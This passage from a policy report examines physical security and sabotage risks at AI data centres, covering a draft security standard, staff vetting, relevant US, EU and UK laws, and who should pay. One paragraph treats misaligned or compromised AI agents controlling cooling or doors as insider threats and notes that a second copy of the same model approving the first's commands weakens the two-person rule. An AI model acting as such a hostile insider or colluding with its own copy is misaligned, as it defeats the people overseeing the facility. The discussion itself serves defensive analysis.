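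The draft focuses on protecting information, which leaves a gap in its protection against sabotage. Red Zones contain the systems that can reach protected models. A pump room or substation may have no connection to those models, and so may fall outside the Red Zones, even though wrecking it would stop the same accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues list the separation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression as an open question. They also want all machines with direct access to a model's weights kept in a single facility, and admit that this might rule out training across distant sites. Concentrating the machines makes theft harder, but it also gives an attacker with missiles one target instead of several.

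The most important open question is whether a private company can vet people well enough. It cannot search intelligence files, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it monitors staff. Thiergart and colleagues suspect that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. But Thiergart (2025) says in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and models, that existing government clearances are too slow for the industry and that many of its technical staff are not US citizens.

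They also ask whether certification is worth much when a company's own security chief grants it. A government inspector would be more independent, but few governments have inspectors who know how an AI data centre works.

Little public evidence shows how close AI companies are to any of these levels. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, that a few might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were well below that. Her estimate was informal, she leads a campaign for higher security, and she acknowledged that companies don't publish the information. The estimate also concerned RAND's levels, so it provides little evidence about sabotage.

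Thiergart wants companies to treat AI systems as a new kind of insider. An AI agent that adjusts a data centre's cooling or opens its doors has an insider's access, authority and knowledge of the facility. Her group's draft describes misaligned or compromised models as a distinct insider threat, but leaves specific defences to later versions. The comparison helps in deciding what an agent may control, but agents differ from human insiders in several ways. An agent has no criminal record to check and may not fear prison, though an operator can test it thousands of times before giving it access, log every command and cut it off immediately. The two-person rule may also be weaker if a second copy of the same model approves the first copy's commands. Both may have the same flaw, so the chance that both are hostile could be close to *p*, the chance that one is, instead of $p^2$. A human or a very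 different system should give the second approval.

### What the law requires

The draft standard is voluntary, and most binding rules either protect something next to the AI data centre or apply to it only in part.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-014 (US) | Owners of the most important transmission substations | A security plan that an outside expert reviews |
| NIS2 (EU) | Medium and large providers of data centre services | Risk management and prompt incident reports |
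| Critical Entities Resilience Directive (EU) | Essential operators in energy, transport, water and other sectors | Protection against all hazards, including sabotage |
| Critical national infrastructure designation (UK) | Data centres | No new duties, but government support |

US regulators approved the CIP-014 standard in 2014 in response to the Metcalf shooting. It requires grid companies to identify which of their large substations could cause instability or cascading blackouts if someone disabled them, and to have a third party verify the list. The companies must then assess the threats to each substation on the list and write a plan to protect it.

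CIP-014 applies to substations whose loss would endanger the wider grid, not to those whose loss would only cut power to local customers. It would probably not have covered the Moore County substations, whose loss caused a local blackout without endangering the rest of the network. A substation that supplies one data centre may be exempt for the same reason. After Moore County, the organisation that writes the grid standards reviewed CIP-014 and did not recommend extending it to more substations. Limiting it this way may be a sensible use of grid companies' money, but a data centre's owner should not assume that the standard protects its own supply.

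NIS2 is mainly a cybersecurity law, but it also requires companies to protect the physical surroundings of their computers. Mondaq's *Why Data Centers Are High-value Targets For Cyber Attacks* points out that operators of data centres and cloud services may each have duties under it. Companies covered by the law must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Detailed EU rules from October 2024 add background checks where a job requires them, procedures for departing staff, and control of entry to the site. However, the law's definition of a data centre service excludes data centres that a company owns and runs only for its own use. An AI developer that trains models in its own building might therefore escape these duties, unless its other services bring it under the law.

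The Critical Entities Resilience Directive exempts digital infrastructure, including data centres, from its main duties, on the ground that NIS2 already covers them. The directive deals with physical threats and insiders, and provides for background checks on people in sensitive roles. The power company that supplies a data centre may have to meet its requirements even though the data centre does not.

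In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, the first new sector since 2015. The designation gave operators a dedicated team of officials and better access to security agencies during an incident, but imposed no legal obligations. NPSA, Britain's protective security agency, publishes advice for data centre owners, including on how to make it harder for hostile people to study a site before an attack. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill that, in its original form, would regulate data centres of 1 MW or more, or 10 MW or more if a company runs them only for itself. It would therefore cover the private AI sites that the EU's definition leaves out.

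In the United States, WilmerHale's advice to developers focuses on the rules for foreign investment, access to sensitive data and chip exports. These rules can affect where a company builds and who may own a share, but they do not require two people to be present in a server hall.

### American proposals in 2026

Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from the part of Virginia with the world's densest cluster of data centres, introduced four bills on 8 September. They cover location, energy costs, measurement of resources, and security, according to MeriTalk's *Subramanyam Calls for Community-first Approach to Data Centers*. The security bill, the Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act, would call for a federal strategy against adversaries, according to IANS's *Indian-American lawmaker unveils rapid US data centre expansion plan* (2026). A strategy would not by itself require owners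 to vet technicians or lock pump rooms.

At an April 2026 House hearing on critical infrastructure in general, witnesses warned that staff losses and weak supply chains were limiting the Department of Homeland Security's response to cyber and physical attacks (Broadband Breakfast, *Experts Warn Lagging IT And Communications Technology Threatens U.S. Security*, 2026). In June, *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that a law on the security and sustainability of the government's own data centres was close to expiry, with no apparent replacement.

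Outside Congress, researchers want the government to do more. Rajic (2026), in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), urges policymakers to consider protecting the buildings behind digital services as they multiply. Besides a security standard with rising levels, IAPS recommends public funding for research on defences that companies neglect, a system for sharing incidents and near misses with governments, and a move away from Chinese suppliers for key components.

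Sharing reports of near misses would be particularly useful against sabotage because the public count of incidents is uncertain. IAPS notes that most AI companies have no duty to report incidents, and that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no links to a foreign government. A company that sees only its own site would struggle to judge this. The reports could also show whether the same contractor or faulty part appears at several sites.

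### Who should pay?

The case for making owners pay is that they profit from the data centre and choose its location and design. Subramanyam's plan would have large facilities pay for stronger security for themselves and nearby infrastructure, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia congressman shares proposal calling for regulation of data centers*. The industry replies that it already contributes a great deal. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres should bring in about $1.2 billion in tax in 2026, nearly 40% of the county's budget, and the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, points out that this money helps pay for the police.

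Congress has shown some willingness to charge data centres, at least for electricity. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill that would have state regulators consider making data centres above 100 MW pay for the grid upgrades they need. The bill stalled in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). It did not cover security, so the vote is only a rough guide to what Congress might do about security.

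The case for public money is that better security also benefits people other than the company that buys it. IAPS argues that companies underinvest in security because they do not bear the full cost of a breach. As an illustration, suppose better protection costs $30 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a successful attack from 2% to 1%. If an attack would cost the owner $1 billion, the protection saves the owner an average of $10 million a year, so the owner will not buy it. If the attack would also cost customers and the public $4 billion, the total saving averages $50 million a year, and the protection is worth buying. A government could correct the underinvestment with a subsidy or a legal requirement.

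Defending a data centre against another state's missiles is more obviously a public responsibility, since no one expects companies to run their own air defences. The owner is responsible for maintaining a working badge system. Most of the dispute is about measures between these two, such as guarding a substation that also serves nearby towns.

Current spending seems low. In a report for the Security Industry Association, Dunton (2025) says physical protection gets 5% or less of many construction budgets, and sometimes below 1% at the largest companies, and is often cut late in the design. The association's members sell security equipment, so they benefit from higher spending. A small share also doesn't prove neglect, because the cost of a fence doesn't rise with the cost of the building behind it. The late cuts are more worrying, because they suggest that some owners decide on security by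 what is left in the budget.

### Would binding rules slow construction?

AI companies are building as fast as they can, and any requirement that delays a finished data centre would be expensive. At the illustrative $100,000 an hour used earlier, a cluster that waits a month for an inspector loses $72 million of computing time. Strict vetting could delay a project even more if there are too few approved electricians.

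Rules that apply from the start of a project need not cause much delay. A grid connection often takes years longer than the building, so there is usually time to design better walls and vet staff while waiting for power. Some developers avoid this wait by generating their own electricity, and they would have less time. IAPS also expects early security to be cheaper than later alterations. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* recommends involving security staff before a company buys land, when it can still choose a site with two separate power routes.

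Governments could reward companies for better security by helping them build faster. Thiergart suggests cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations for companies that reach a certain security level. That would make security attractive to companies that care mostly about time, but exemptions from fire or electrical safety rules would be a bad idea because data centres burn as easily as other buildings.

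A stronger objection to binding rules is that nobody yet knows exactly what to require. Version 0.1 leaves major questions open, including whether its vetting would work, and a law that copied it now might force companies to spend heavily on measures designed to protect secrets on paper. Strict rules in one country could also push construction abroad. IAPS expects energy shortages and permits to do so even without such rules, and thinks many of the sites outside the West will be especially vulnerable.

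These objections apply much less to basic measures. Cancelling people's access as soon as they leave, keeping records of who enters, protecting the controls for power and cooling, and reporting serious incidents would cost little and hardly delay construction. A government could require these first and wait for trials of the two-person rule and private vetting before demanding more. But a basic standard would do little to stop the strongest attackers RAND describes, and companies might treat it as enough.
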